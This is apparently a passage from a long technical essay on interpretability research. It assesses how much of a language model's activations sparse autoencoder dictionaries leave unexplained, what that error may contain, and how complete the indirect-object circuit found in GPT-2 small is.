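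Still, the entries are much easier to label than neurons. One of Anthropic's researchers rated a sample of both without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median dictionary entry scored 12, meaning he had a confident, specific hypothesis that fitted the evidence. In these tests, a network that nobody could read neuron by neuron became partly readable through dictionary entries. That counts against any version of the "grown, not crafted" argument in which the numbers inside a network are inherently opaque.

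For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues report that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and that the SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance at one layer, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. They acknowledge in the abstract that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture the model's computations.

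About 65 per cent of the entries in the 34-million-entry dictionary were dead, meaning that they weren't active once in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left around 12 million live entries. Amodei's count of "over 30 million" features seems to refer to this dictionary. If it does, most of those features were never active in the sample, though some may have represented things too rare to appear in it. OpenAI largely solved the problem of dead entries within weeks. Gao and colleagues changed how training starts and added a second loss term that revives dead entries, and only 7 per cent of their 16 million entries were dead.

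### What it costs to do better

Gao and colleagues also measured how the error shrinks as the dictionary grows. They fitted a formula to SAEs trained on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, with n for the number of entries and k for the number active at once:

unexplained = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

With 32 active entries, the formula puts the unexplained variance at about 42 per cent for a dictionary of 131,072 entries and about 30 per cent for one of 16 million. Making the dictionary 128 times as large therefore removes less than a third of the error. The formula's second term doesn't depend on the dictionary size, n, so it predicts that some error would remain however large the dictionary became.

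Allowing more active entries is an easier way to improve the score. With 128 active entries instead of 32, the share that the larger dictionary leaves unexplained falls to about 23 per cent. But the formula holds only while k, the number of active entries, is small, because rebuilding the stream becomes trivial when there are as many active entries as the stream has dimensions.

Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active entries, and that their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that each generation of models is harder to interpret than the last. OpenAI writes in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that a full map of the concepts in frontier models may need billions or trillions of features, which would be challenging even with its improved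 methods. The companies that train such models might be able to afford dictionaries that large, but their spending would have to increase as the models grew.

### Open dictionaries since 2025

Most outside researchers can't run these tests on Claude or GPT-4 because they don't have the weights. They use open models and, increasingly, dictionaries that someone else has trained. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the largest set discussed here, for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for three places in every layer, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million entries.

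Their SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each dictionary entry its own learned threshold. Strengths below the threshold become zero, and strengths above it stay the same. The training loss penalizes the number of active entries rather than their total strength. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that training also used a version of Matryoshka loss, which trains the first part of the dictionary to give a decent reconstruction without the rest. This encourages the SAE to keep general features as well as specific ones.

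The team measured the fraction of variance unexplained and the rise in loss after splicing, without scaling that rise against a baseline that could make it look better. The unexplained variance was roughly the same for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but the loss rose consistently more when the team spliced into the residual stream. This makes sense because an error there affects everything the earlier layers have contributed, while the rest of the stream dilutes an error in one component's output.

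*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports another mismatch, in the open model Qwen3-4B. SAEs for the attention outputs explained a high share of the variance. SAEs for the MLP outputs in the middle layers explained notably less but preserved the model's predictions better. Judging the SAEs by variance alone would therefore favor the ones that captured less of what the model needs.

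*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes an extreme example of this, from measurements of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the text of 88 articles. At layer 4, a single direction accounts for 93 per cent of the variance. An SAE that rebuilt only that direction would still explain 93 per cent of the variance. In untrained copies of the model, the largest direction accounts for about 5 per cent at most, so training produced the imbalance. After the final rescaling step, just before the model computes its scores for the next token, the largest direction accounts for only 6 per cent. The dominant direction may have some function in the middle layers, but its size there is a poor guide to how much of the model's knowledge it carries. Larger models may differ, but a figure such as "at least 65 per cent of variance" is hard to interpret without knowing how evenly the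 variance is spread.

The loss-recovered figures for open models are high. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a group of SAEs with about 64,000 entries each, trained on Qwen3-8B, recovered between 97 and 99 per cent. GPT-4's SAE scored about the same by the method Gao and colleagues distrust, so these figures don't show that the gap has closed.

None of these newer figures comes from a frontier model, so we can't infer from them whether the tenfold loss of compute in GPT-4 would be larger or smaller in its successors. The dictionaries used for Qwen3-8B also had far fewer entries than the one OpenAI used. McDougall and colleagues note that there is still no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality reliably. They write that they are now less excited about researching new SAE architectures than about using SAEs on real tasks, a change of priorities for a team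 that had worked hard on the architectures.

### Good scores from the wrong features

A dictionary can rebuild activations well and still contain the wrong features. In the earlier example of the plane with A, B and C, the correct dictionary left 12.5 per cent of the variance unexplained. An SAE with six entries, one for each of the six vectors that occur, could rebuild every vector perfectly using one entry at a time. But it would have an entry for "A and B together", and its entry for A would be inactive whenever B was present. Anyone who studied this dictionary would conclude that the model has six features, no two of which can occur together. Gao and colleagues note that, in the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active entry could reconstruct everything while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

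A wrong number of active entries (L0) can cause a similar error even when the dictionary is the right size. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that researchers have been wrong to treat it as a free choice between a sparser code and a more accurate one. If L0 is too low, the SAE mixes features that tend to occur together, because mixing improves the reconstruction.

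For example, suppose two features, A and B, lie on perpendicular directions. Out of 1,000 inputs, both are active on eight, A alone on one, B alone on one, and neither on the rest. The SAE has two entries but can use only one per input.

| Dictionary | Inputs it fails to rebuild | Total squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; B | The eight with both | 8 | 55% |
| Halfway between A and B; B | The one with A alone | 0.5 | 97% |

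The correct dictionary scores much worse because it has to leave out either A or B on each of the eight inputs, while the mixed entry covers both. Training minimizes error, so it would favor the mixed entry, and a researcher who compared the two scores would too. If the SAE could use two entries at a time, the correct dictionary would rebuild all 1,000 inputs exactly, and mixing would not reduce the error.

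Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that setting L0 too high also leads to mixed features, and that most commonly used SAEs have it too low. If they're right, many published features are blends of what the model represents, and the reconstruction scores didn't reveal this. Their method for finding the correct value worked in toy models, where they knew the true features. In real language models, they can only show that it agrees with another test, which measures how well a few entries can pick out known concepts.

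Earlier results from Gao and colleagues fit this. They tested whether single entries in SAEs for the small model GPT-2 matched 61 known distinctions, such as the sentiment of a text or its language. As they allowed more active entries, the match first improved and then got worse, as you would expect if the right number is somewhere in the middle. The evidence on how easily entries can be explained is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that entries become harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens as the number active goes up, but in Gemma Scope 2 a higher L0 made little difference to how well a language model could explain the entries. A blend of two features that nearly always occur together may be easy to label, so I wouldn't take good labels as proof that the sparsity is right.

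*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares seven SAEs for Qwen3-8B that had broadly similar sparsity but were trained on different amounts of data. The one with the most data had the highest loss recovered, at 98.9 per cent, but came last on four other measures, including how well a single entry could identify a known concept. An SAE trained on a hundredth of the data recovered only half a percentage point less and did better on all four. The differences are mostly small and come from one model, but they suggest that selecting SAEs by loss recovered, the standard score, can favour one that is worse on other measures. The paper's subtitle states a broader conclusion, that functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". Barez and colleagues likewise list the instability of features among the known failures of SAEs, since training again from a different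 random start can produce a different dictionary.

Many of the features are real and recur across models, but researchers have to establish this one feature at a time, and the reconstruction score can't establish it for the whole dictionary. One entry in Anthropic's dictionary for the one-layer model responds to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the entry was active. When Bricken and colleagues removed its contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. The SAE had learned only from activations, not from what the model later did with them, so this is good evidence that the model uses something close to that direction. The researchers also shuffled the model's weights and trained a new dictionary on the result, which gave them entries for single tokens and others that they couldn't make much sense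 of. They then trained a second one-layer model from a different random start and looked for the closest match to each feature. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons.

A possible remedy is to train the SAE on the model's predictions as well. McDougall and colleagues did this for a few of their SAEs by adding a loss term that measures how far the spliced model's probabilities drift from the original's. This pushes the SAE to keep whatever matters for the output, which the variance score doesn't account for. But the SAE can still represent that content with the wrong entries, so the problem of mixed features remains.

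### One layer at a time

The figures for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 each concern a single layer, and even a perfect dictionary for one layer would describe only what the model has represented at that point. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream in the middle of Sonnet, partly because they expected abstract features there and partly because the residual stream is narrower than the MLP and so takes less compute to work with. Anthropic keeps the model's size secret, so outsiders can't say what fraction of its layers this was.

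Suppose an SAE shows that features for "France" and "capital city" are active just before a model answers "Paris". You wouldn't have seen this in the raw activations, but you still don't know how the earlier layers recognised France, or which later ones turned the two features into a name. OpenAI likewise says of its GPT-4 SAE that finding features at one place in the model is only one step, and that much more work is needed to understand how the model computes them and uses them afterwards.

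Transcoders partly achieve this. An SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and approximates the MLP's output, also using only a few active entries. Its error is the difference between the true output and the approximation. If the approximation is good, a researcher can see which input features led to which output features. Gemma Scope 2 has transcoders for every layer, some with a direct path from input to output that handles the simplest part of the MLP's work. McDougall and colleagues found that this path reduced the error. A transcoder approximates only the MLP, so researchers who want to follow an answer through the whole model still have to account for the attention layers.

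## Error studies: what the unrecovered part contains

Researchers can compute an SAE's error by subtracting the rebuilt activation from the true one, but it is much harder to say what the error consists of. If it is made of features like those already in the dictionary, only rarer, then larger dictionaries should find them. If it has some other form, larger SAEs won't close the gap, and researchers will need a different method. MIRI's complaint that the science hasn't got far enough would then be about a lack of ideas as well as a lack of effort.

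### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Interpretability researchers call the missing part "dark matter", but they use the term in two senses. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), uses it for features too rare for current dictionaries to find. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses it for the variance in the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE can miss a large number of features and still leave only a small amount of variance unexplained.

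An SAE found 13 million features in Claude, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, and Olah estimates that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, he argues, there must be at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, or more than a billion, and the missing ones would be correspondingly rarer in the training text. He makes the same point about people, since Claude knew who he was but Anthropic was a long way from extracting a "Chris Olah" feature.

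The argument is weakest where it infers that Claude has a feature for this coffee shop because Claude knows about it. A model might represent the shop as a combination of features for cafés, for the neighbourhood and for the words in the shop's name, much as a postal address picks out one house without needing its own symbol for it. Anthropic asked readers to treat the note like a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) repeats a less speculative example from the study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, which are not obscure, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their dictionary of 34 million entries.

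If all features are equally strong when active and their directions are perpendicular, the share of the variance that the missing features account for depends only on how often they occur. Under these assumptions, if frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is for words, the features ranked between 13 million and 1.3 billion account for about a fifth of the variance. If frequency instead falls with rank to the power 1.5, all the features beyond the first 13 million account for about 0.02 per cent. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so Olah could be right about the number of missing features even if they explain almost none of the error that Engels and colleagues measured.

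Olah adds that a feature's rarity makes it matter less. That is true for the average loss, but less obviously so for safety. A feature for planning an attack on a computer system might be active on very few tokens of ordinary text, but someone checking a model for dangers would care far more about finding it than about finding a feature for commas.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tested whether a linear function of the activation, meaning a weighted sum of its coordinates, could predict the SAE's error. They studied Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using 329 SAEs from two public collections. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit their predictions and the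 rest to test them.

A single weighted sum accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation (R²) in the squared length of the error, which measures how badly the SAE did on each token. Predicting the whole error vector, including its direction, was harder. R² ranged from 15 to 72 per cent and fell as dictionaries got wider or used more entries at once. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

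Suppose an SAE leaves 25 per cent of the variance unexplained and a linear map predicts half of that error. The remainder, which neither the SAE nor the map accounts for, is then 12.5 per cent of the variance. Suppose also that a wider dictionary with the same number of active entries leaves only 20 per cent unexplained. Engels and colleagues found that widening the dictionary at fixed sparsity left the remainder roughly constant in the middle layers of the two Gemma models. The invented numbers in the table follow this pattern.

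| Share of the variance | Narrower dictionary | Wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt by the SAE | 75% | 80% |
| Error that a linear map predicts | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Remainder | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The improvement reduces only the predictable error, so the map's R² falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent even though the SAE is better.

Missing features would produce the predictable kind of error. Suppose a dictionary contains features A and B but lacks C, and all three directions are perpendicular. Whenever C is active, the error is C's strength times C's direction. A linear map can compute that strength from the activation with a dot product and multiply it by the direction, so it predicts the error exactly.

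But researchers can predict an SAE's error without understanding it. An SAE with an empty dictionary always returns zero, so its error is the whole activation. A linear map that copies its input predicts that error perfectly, with an R² of 100 per cent, but reveals nothing about the model. The maps that Engels and colleagues fitted are less trivial, but for a stream 4,000 numbers wide such a map has 16 million weights, none of them labelled. It would therefore be wrong to add the table's 12.5 per cent to the 75 per cent and conclude that researchers understand 87.5 per cent of the layer.

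Engels and colleagues ruled out shrinkage as the full explanation for their result. SAEs tend to return vectors that are slightly too short, by about 10 per cent for the Gemma dictionaries, and a map could predict that shortfall with a vector in the same direction as the activation. But the maps' predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, an angle of about 60 degrees, so they captured more than the shrinkage.

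### Whether the remainder is a different kind of thing

The error can always be split in two, so the split is only interesting if the two parts behave differently. Engels and colleagues compared the parts in three ways.

They first repeated the length prediction on each part of the error. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are rarely active together, its squared length is roughly the sum of the features' separate contributions, so a single weighted sum can estimate it. The prediction was almost perfect for the activations and good for the predictable error, but notably worse for the remainder, which therefore looks less like a sum of ordinary features.

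They then trained a new SAE on each of two roughly equal parts of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary, the predictable part and the remainder. The SAE for the predictable part left 54 per cent of its variance unexplained, and the SAE for the remainder left 59 per cent. A language model described the new dictionary entries and used the descriptions to guess where each entry would be active. It did about 5 percentage points better on the entries learned from the predictable part.

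They also added each part of the error back to the rebuilt activations and measured the loss. Both parts improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, though the predictable part may have helped slightly more for its size.

Engels and colleagues conclude that the split is meaningful, and all the tests support this. But a gap of 5 percentage points is modest evidence for the claim that the two parts might be "fundamentally different". An SAE trained only on the remainder rebuilt 41 per cent of its variance, so the remainder may also contain a fair number of ordinary features.

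### A floor under the error

The hope of explaining everything by scaling depends on how the error shrinks as the dictionary grows. Under a pure power law, every tenfold increase in size removes the same fraction of the error, and you can get as close to zero as you can afford. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 is instead a power law with a constant added:

unexplained = floor + b × n^(−s)

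Here n is the number of entries, and b and s are positive constants for a given number of active entries. With 32 active entries, the floor is about 20 per cent of the variance. The dictionary of 16 million entries left about 30 per cent unexplained at that sparsity, so two-thirds of its error would remain however large the dictionary became. A dictionary with a trillion entries would still leave about 22 per cent unexplained.

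Raising the number of active entries to 128 lowers the floor only a little, to about 18 per cent. These figures extrapolate a fitted curve far beyond the size of any dictionary yet trained, and a different curve with a lower floor might fit the same data nearly as well. They also describe only one kind of SAE. A floor for SAEs would show that larger dictionaries of the same kind can't explain the rest, but other methods might.

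How much the floor limits understanding depends on what the unrecovered part contains. According to Engels and colleagues, Gao and colleagues suspected that activations have components with a denser structure than SAE features, such as random noise. Researchers lose nothing by missing noise that the model doesn't use, but if the model does use the unrecovered part, a fifth of a layer's variance could contain mechanisms that SAEs will never reveal.

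Engels and colleagues propose splitting the error into three components:

error = features not yet learned + dense components + error the SAE introduces

As the dictionary grows, fewer features remain unlearned, while the dense components and the introduced error stay much the same. In this model, the unpredictable remainder is mostly introduced error. The researchers also fitted a power law plus a constant to the total error in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The fitted constant was higher than the unpredictable remainder, so some predictable error would persist at any dictionary size, which they attribute to dense components. In other layers the remainder shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were few SAEs to compare.

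To check that the method could tell dense components from introduced error, the researchers used an SAE's own output as artificial activations. They then added noise to the input to imitate dense components, or to the reconstruction to imitate introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 and 0.90. The check failed when they instead built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions. They attribute this to random vectors being a known poor imitation of real activations, but treating the remainder as introduced error still depends on real features being arranged much as SAE entries are.

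### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

Two errors of the same size can change a model's predictions by very different amounts. In 2024 Wes Gurnee called SAE errors pathological after comparing them with random ones. He replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the true activation, and measured how much each replacement changed the model's next-token probabilities. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) reports that the SAE reconstruction changed them 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did.

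Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee changed the baseline by moving the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. Engels and colleagues report that the effect disappeared with this baseline.

The choice of baseline matters because random changes are unusually harmless. If later layers respond to only 200 of the stream's 2,000 dimensions, a random change puts only about a tenth of its squared length into those 200. The difference between two real activations may lie almost entirely within them, because that is where real activations vary in ways the model uses. SAE errors therefore look harmful compared with random changes but ordinary compared with changes that resemble real content.

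This resolves the puzzle, but it also suggests that SAE errors lie largely in directions that matter to the model. The error might be meaningful content that the SAE left out or wrongly put in, and the comparison can't distinguish the two. The experiment where Engels and colleagues added back each half of the error has the same limitation. Restoring the remainder improves the model's predictions, but it would do so whether it supplied missing content or cancelled content that the SAE had wrongly added.

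Claflin, an independent researcher, repeated Gurnee's test on the middle layer of an open model with 3 billion weights and got a ratio of about 3. He suspects that SAEs miss how features combine, so that "surprise" with "birthday" means something different from "surprise" with "diagnosis". He therefore trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its features, using both weighted sums and products of pairs of features. The ratio fell to 2.1, but almost all of that improvement came from the weighted sums, which a better or larger SAE might have learned anyway. The products alone reduced the excess damage by less than 1 per cent. When he trained everything together from the start, the products alone cut the damage by 8.6 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for the weighted sums. He used Gurnee's random baseline, so the objection from Heimersheim and his colleagues also applies to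 his results.

Some of the error in a layer also comes from identifiable places earlier in the model. Engels and colleagues took the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and used them to predict what the layer's own SAE had missed. Each reconstruction accounted for only 6 to 10 per cent of the total error. Even so, this helps people who trace answers through a model and have to include the error at each step as an unlabelled item.

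### Rare features and dictionaries for one subject

In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) gave an early list of possible causes of the reconstruction error: researchers might be training SAEs badly or allowing too few active entries, the signal might be partly dense, or the basic assumptions behind SAEs might be mistaken. Rare features are another possible cause, and the most hopeful one, because researchers would only need to find more of them.

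If general dictionaries have no room for rare features, a dictionary for a single subject should do better. O'Neill and colleagues at Parsed, a London company, tested this with medicine. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions with their answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. At every level of sparsity they tried, their SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than Google's general dictionaries for the same models. A linear map could also predict less of the remaining error. Both results are what you would expect if the predictable error consists largely of features that the general dictionaries left out. The entries were also more medical. Some responded to infectious mononucleosis or to the hair cells of the ear, while examples from the general dictionary included the word "often" and forms of "get".

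The comparison makes the medical SAEs look somewhat better than they are. About 94 per cent of their questions came from one multiple-choice exam collection, and an SAE can rebuild such uniform text partly by learning its format. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that SAEs of reasonable size can learn every feature a subject requires. However, they had no list of the required features to check this against, and a largely unpredictable error remained.

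Their approach also helps less with a general-purpose model, because someone would have to train a dictionary for each subject and know in advance which one to consult, and a worrying plan might mix chemistry with computer security and flattery. The choice of training text matters even for ordinary behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues mention earlier research in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text lacked features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. The features were missing because of the training data, and researchers could not have detected the gap from the SAE's score on general text.

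### Features that need more than one direction

Each dictionary entry is a single direction, which suits a property that is either absent or present to some degree. The days of the week are different because they form a cycle. Engels and colleagues had earlier found circular representations in the open models Mistral and Llama. Olah suggests testing whether a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence that the days are one continuous feature rather than seven separate ones. Researchers call a feature that fills a curve or surface a feature manifold.

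Anthropic's note distinguishes this from a more serious worry. Features might take up several dimensions and still add together, growing stronger as they move away from zero. Most interpretability research could then continue with little change. If features didn't combine by addition at all, Olah writes, it would be "back to the drawing board". Something like this has been found in small recurrent networks trained on artificial data, which are an older design and very different from a modern chatbot. Engels and colleagues describe the features there as "onion-like", and no linear subspace contains them.

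Manifolds could also harm SAEs indirectly, by using up dictionary entries that rarer features need. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle and the SAE can use only one entry at a time. Four evenly spaced directions leave about 18 per cent of the circle's variance unexplained, eight leave about 5 per cent, and 24 leave about 0.6 per cent. Each additional entry reduces the error a little but reveals no new feature, since the whole circle is one feature. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling for dozens of entries.

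They then worked out when this would become a serious problem. Their model has two exponents, and i is a feature's rank by frequency:

frequency of feature i ∝ i^−(1+α)

loss on a feature that has n entries ∝ n^−β

A large α means rare features are very rare, so finding another one reduces the total loss only slightly. A small β means additional entries keep improving the fit to a manifold. Training puts each entry wherever it reduces the loss most. The number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size, N, if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In a simulation with a single very common manifold among otherwise simple features, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

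Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of real manifolds. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05, which is low enough to cause the problem. But points on a hollow sphere all have the same strength, while real features vary in strength. When the points lay at different distances from the centre, the SAEs used about two entries per dimension, and adding more brought no further gain. Michaud and colleagues call this result probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

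Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of entries crowding onto one manifold in Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Such entries should have directions very close to each other. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 entries had such a close neighbour. In the one dictionary they examined further, those neighbours were all dead, so the SAE was not using them to cover a manifold. Dictionaries for an older image model had more entries with close neighbours, though some of those may be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, but for language models their evidence leans towards manifolds being real and not the reason so many features are missing.

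### Dense components

SAEs rely on each activation being a sum of a few entries from a long list. An SAE can't describe a component that is present on most tokens and spread over many directions, because it can use only a few entries per token. Engels and colleagues infer such a component from the error floor, but they don't know what it is.

The dense component that researchers understand best is a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in the middle layers of many models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* traces it to a few enormous activation values that earlier research had linked to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a great deal of attention almost regardless of the input. Because this direction inflates the share of variance an SAE explains, it can hide large failures elsewhere. If the direction holds 99 per cent of the variance and the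 SAE reconstructs it perfectly, an overall error of 0.3 per cent means a 30 per cent error on everything else. The SAEs trained for that paper on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, who wrote the paper, removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards to test whether it also makes SAEs worse at everything else. The remaining error fell by 33.9 per cent in Qwen but only by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models they tested. In most models, this direction distorts the score but causes little of the error. The distortion is milder in Google's newer Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, where about 2.1 times as much is unexplained outside the direction as the total suggests.

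### Errors that the SAE adds

The SAE introduces some of the error. If it wrongly activates its entry for cats on a sentence about dogs, the error includes "minus cat", even though the model did not represent a cat. A researcher who treated the whole error as hidden model content would mistake this term for something in the model.

In a real case, Delisle and Tan found that SAEs often build the dominant direction from several entries. Each entry points partly along that direction and partly elsewhere, and the unwanted parts cancel out. Removing one of these entries broke the cancellation and made the model's predictions much worse, so the entry appeared extremely important. They ranked GPT-2's entries by the damage from removing each one, then retrained the SAE from a different random start. On average, 47 of the top 50 entries had no match in the new dictionary, compared with about 27 of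 50 entries chosen at random.

If introduced error came mainly from the encoder, a better encoder should remove it. Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries fixed and used a slower search to choose the active entries and their strengths for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent and left the remainder almost unchanged. Either the dictionary itself is faulty, or the remainder contains more of the model than they suggest.

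An SAE with a faulty dictionary can leave a third of the variance unexplained even when the data contains no exotic structure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three of four common SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but one of these three recovered only 3 of the features. TopK, the method that OpenAI used on GPT-4, recovered 99.9 per cent of them from the same data. On a harder test, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other designs between 7 and 9 per cent, because training for reconstruction favours the most frequent features. An SAE can therefore miss a rare feature even when its dictionary has plenty of room for it.

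## Ablation tests and proofs: how complete the best-understood circuits are

Feature dictionaries are meant to cover everything a layer represents, but they leave out a good deal. Some researchers have instead aimed for a complete account of something much smaller, such as one narrow task in a model small enough to study closely. If anyone has met MIRI's Deep Blue standard for a trained network, it was probably in this work. Researchers usually check such an account by ablation, which means replacing a component's activations with an uninformative value to see what changes.

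### A circuit for one kind of sentence

The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small does this. The model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

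The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The researchers measured the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before the scores are converted into probabilities. The average was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the model preferred the right name on 99.3 per cent of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy at about 80 per cent, presumably because it counts an answer as wrong whenever any word other than the right name ranks first.

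A person could solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and saying the remaining one. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar, working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced one head's contribution to a chosen later component with its contribution from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, that connection mattered. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

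| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Marks the word after the first "John" as coming after "John" |
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", finds the first and records its position |
| Induction | Records the same position, using the marks from the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | Steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
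| Negative Name Mover | Attends to a name and lowers its score |
| Backup Name Mover | Copies the name when the Name Mover Heads are out of action |

The evidence for some of these roles is strong. When the researchers fed names to the three Name Mover Heads, each head's output ranked the same name among its top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The purpose of the Negative Name Mover Heads is less certain. They may help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

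Researchers found the Backup Name Mover Heads by accident when they disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads took over the job. The researchers suspect the cause is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. This backup behaviour complicates every ablation test, because removing a part to find out what it does can change what other parts do.

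### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

An explanation of a model is faithful if running it in place of the model produces the same behaviour. To test this, Wang and colleagues left their circuit intact and replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. Averaging removes the particular names but keeps what the sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. This made "Mary" 22 times as likely as "John", compared with 35 times in the full model.

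The 87 per cent figure covers one behaviour on one family of sentences, and does not show whether the circuit still works when those sentences are paraphrased. It also takes the MLPs as given, because the researchers did not intervene on them in the main experiments. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. They list the MLPs, the rescaling steps and the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition Heads among the things they do not understand.

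A circuit can also be faithful and still miss half of the mechanism. If a model has two separate circuits that do the same job, a researcher who found only one would get a perfect score for faithfulness, and would discover the other only by disabling the first. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing how well each performed the task.

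The circuit and the model stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search that picked heads one at a time to maximise the disagreement found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original 3.56. The disagreement can be this large even though the intact circuit reproduces 87 per cent of the behaviour. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers left them for future work.

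The remaining criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to make a difference in some setting. All 26 heads passed, though for some the effect was as little as 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the backup and negative heads, among others. The simpler circuit's logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's differed by 0.46. Selecting circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore favor the simpler one, even though it omits ten heads known to be involved.

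The researchers also used the circuit to find a way to confuse the model, which is a better sign that they understood it. If the model rules out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. They added a sentence about Mary having a good day between the trip to the store and the gift of milk. The model then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" on 23 per cent of such sentences, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra "John" in the added sentence had no such effect. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account does not cover.

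### How the score depends on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit with seemingly harmless changes to the method. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same method.

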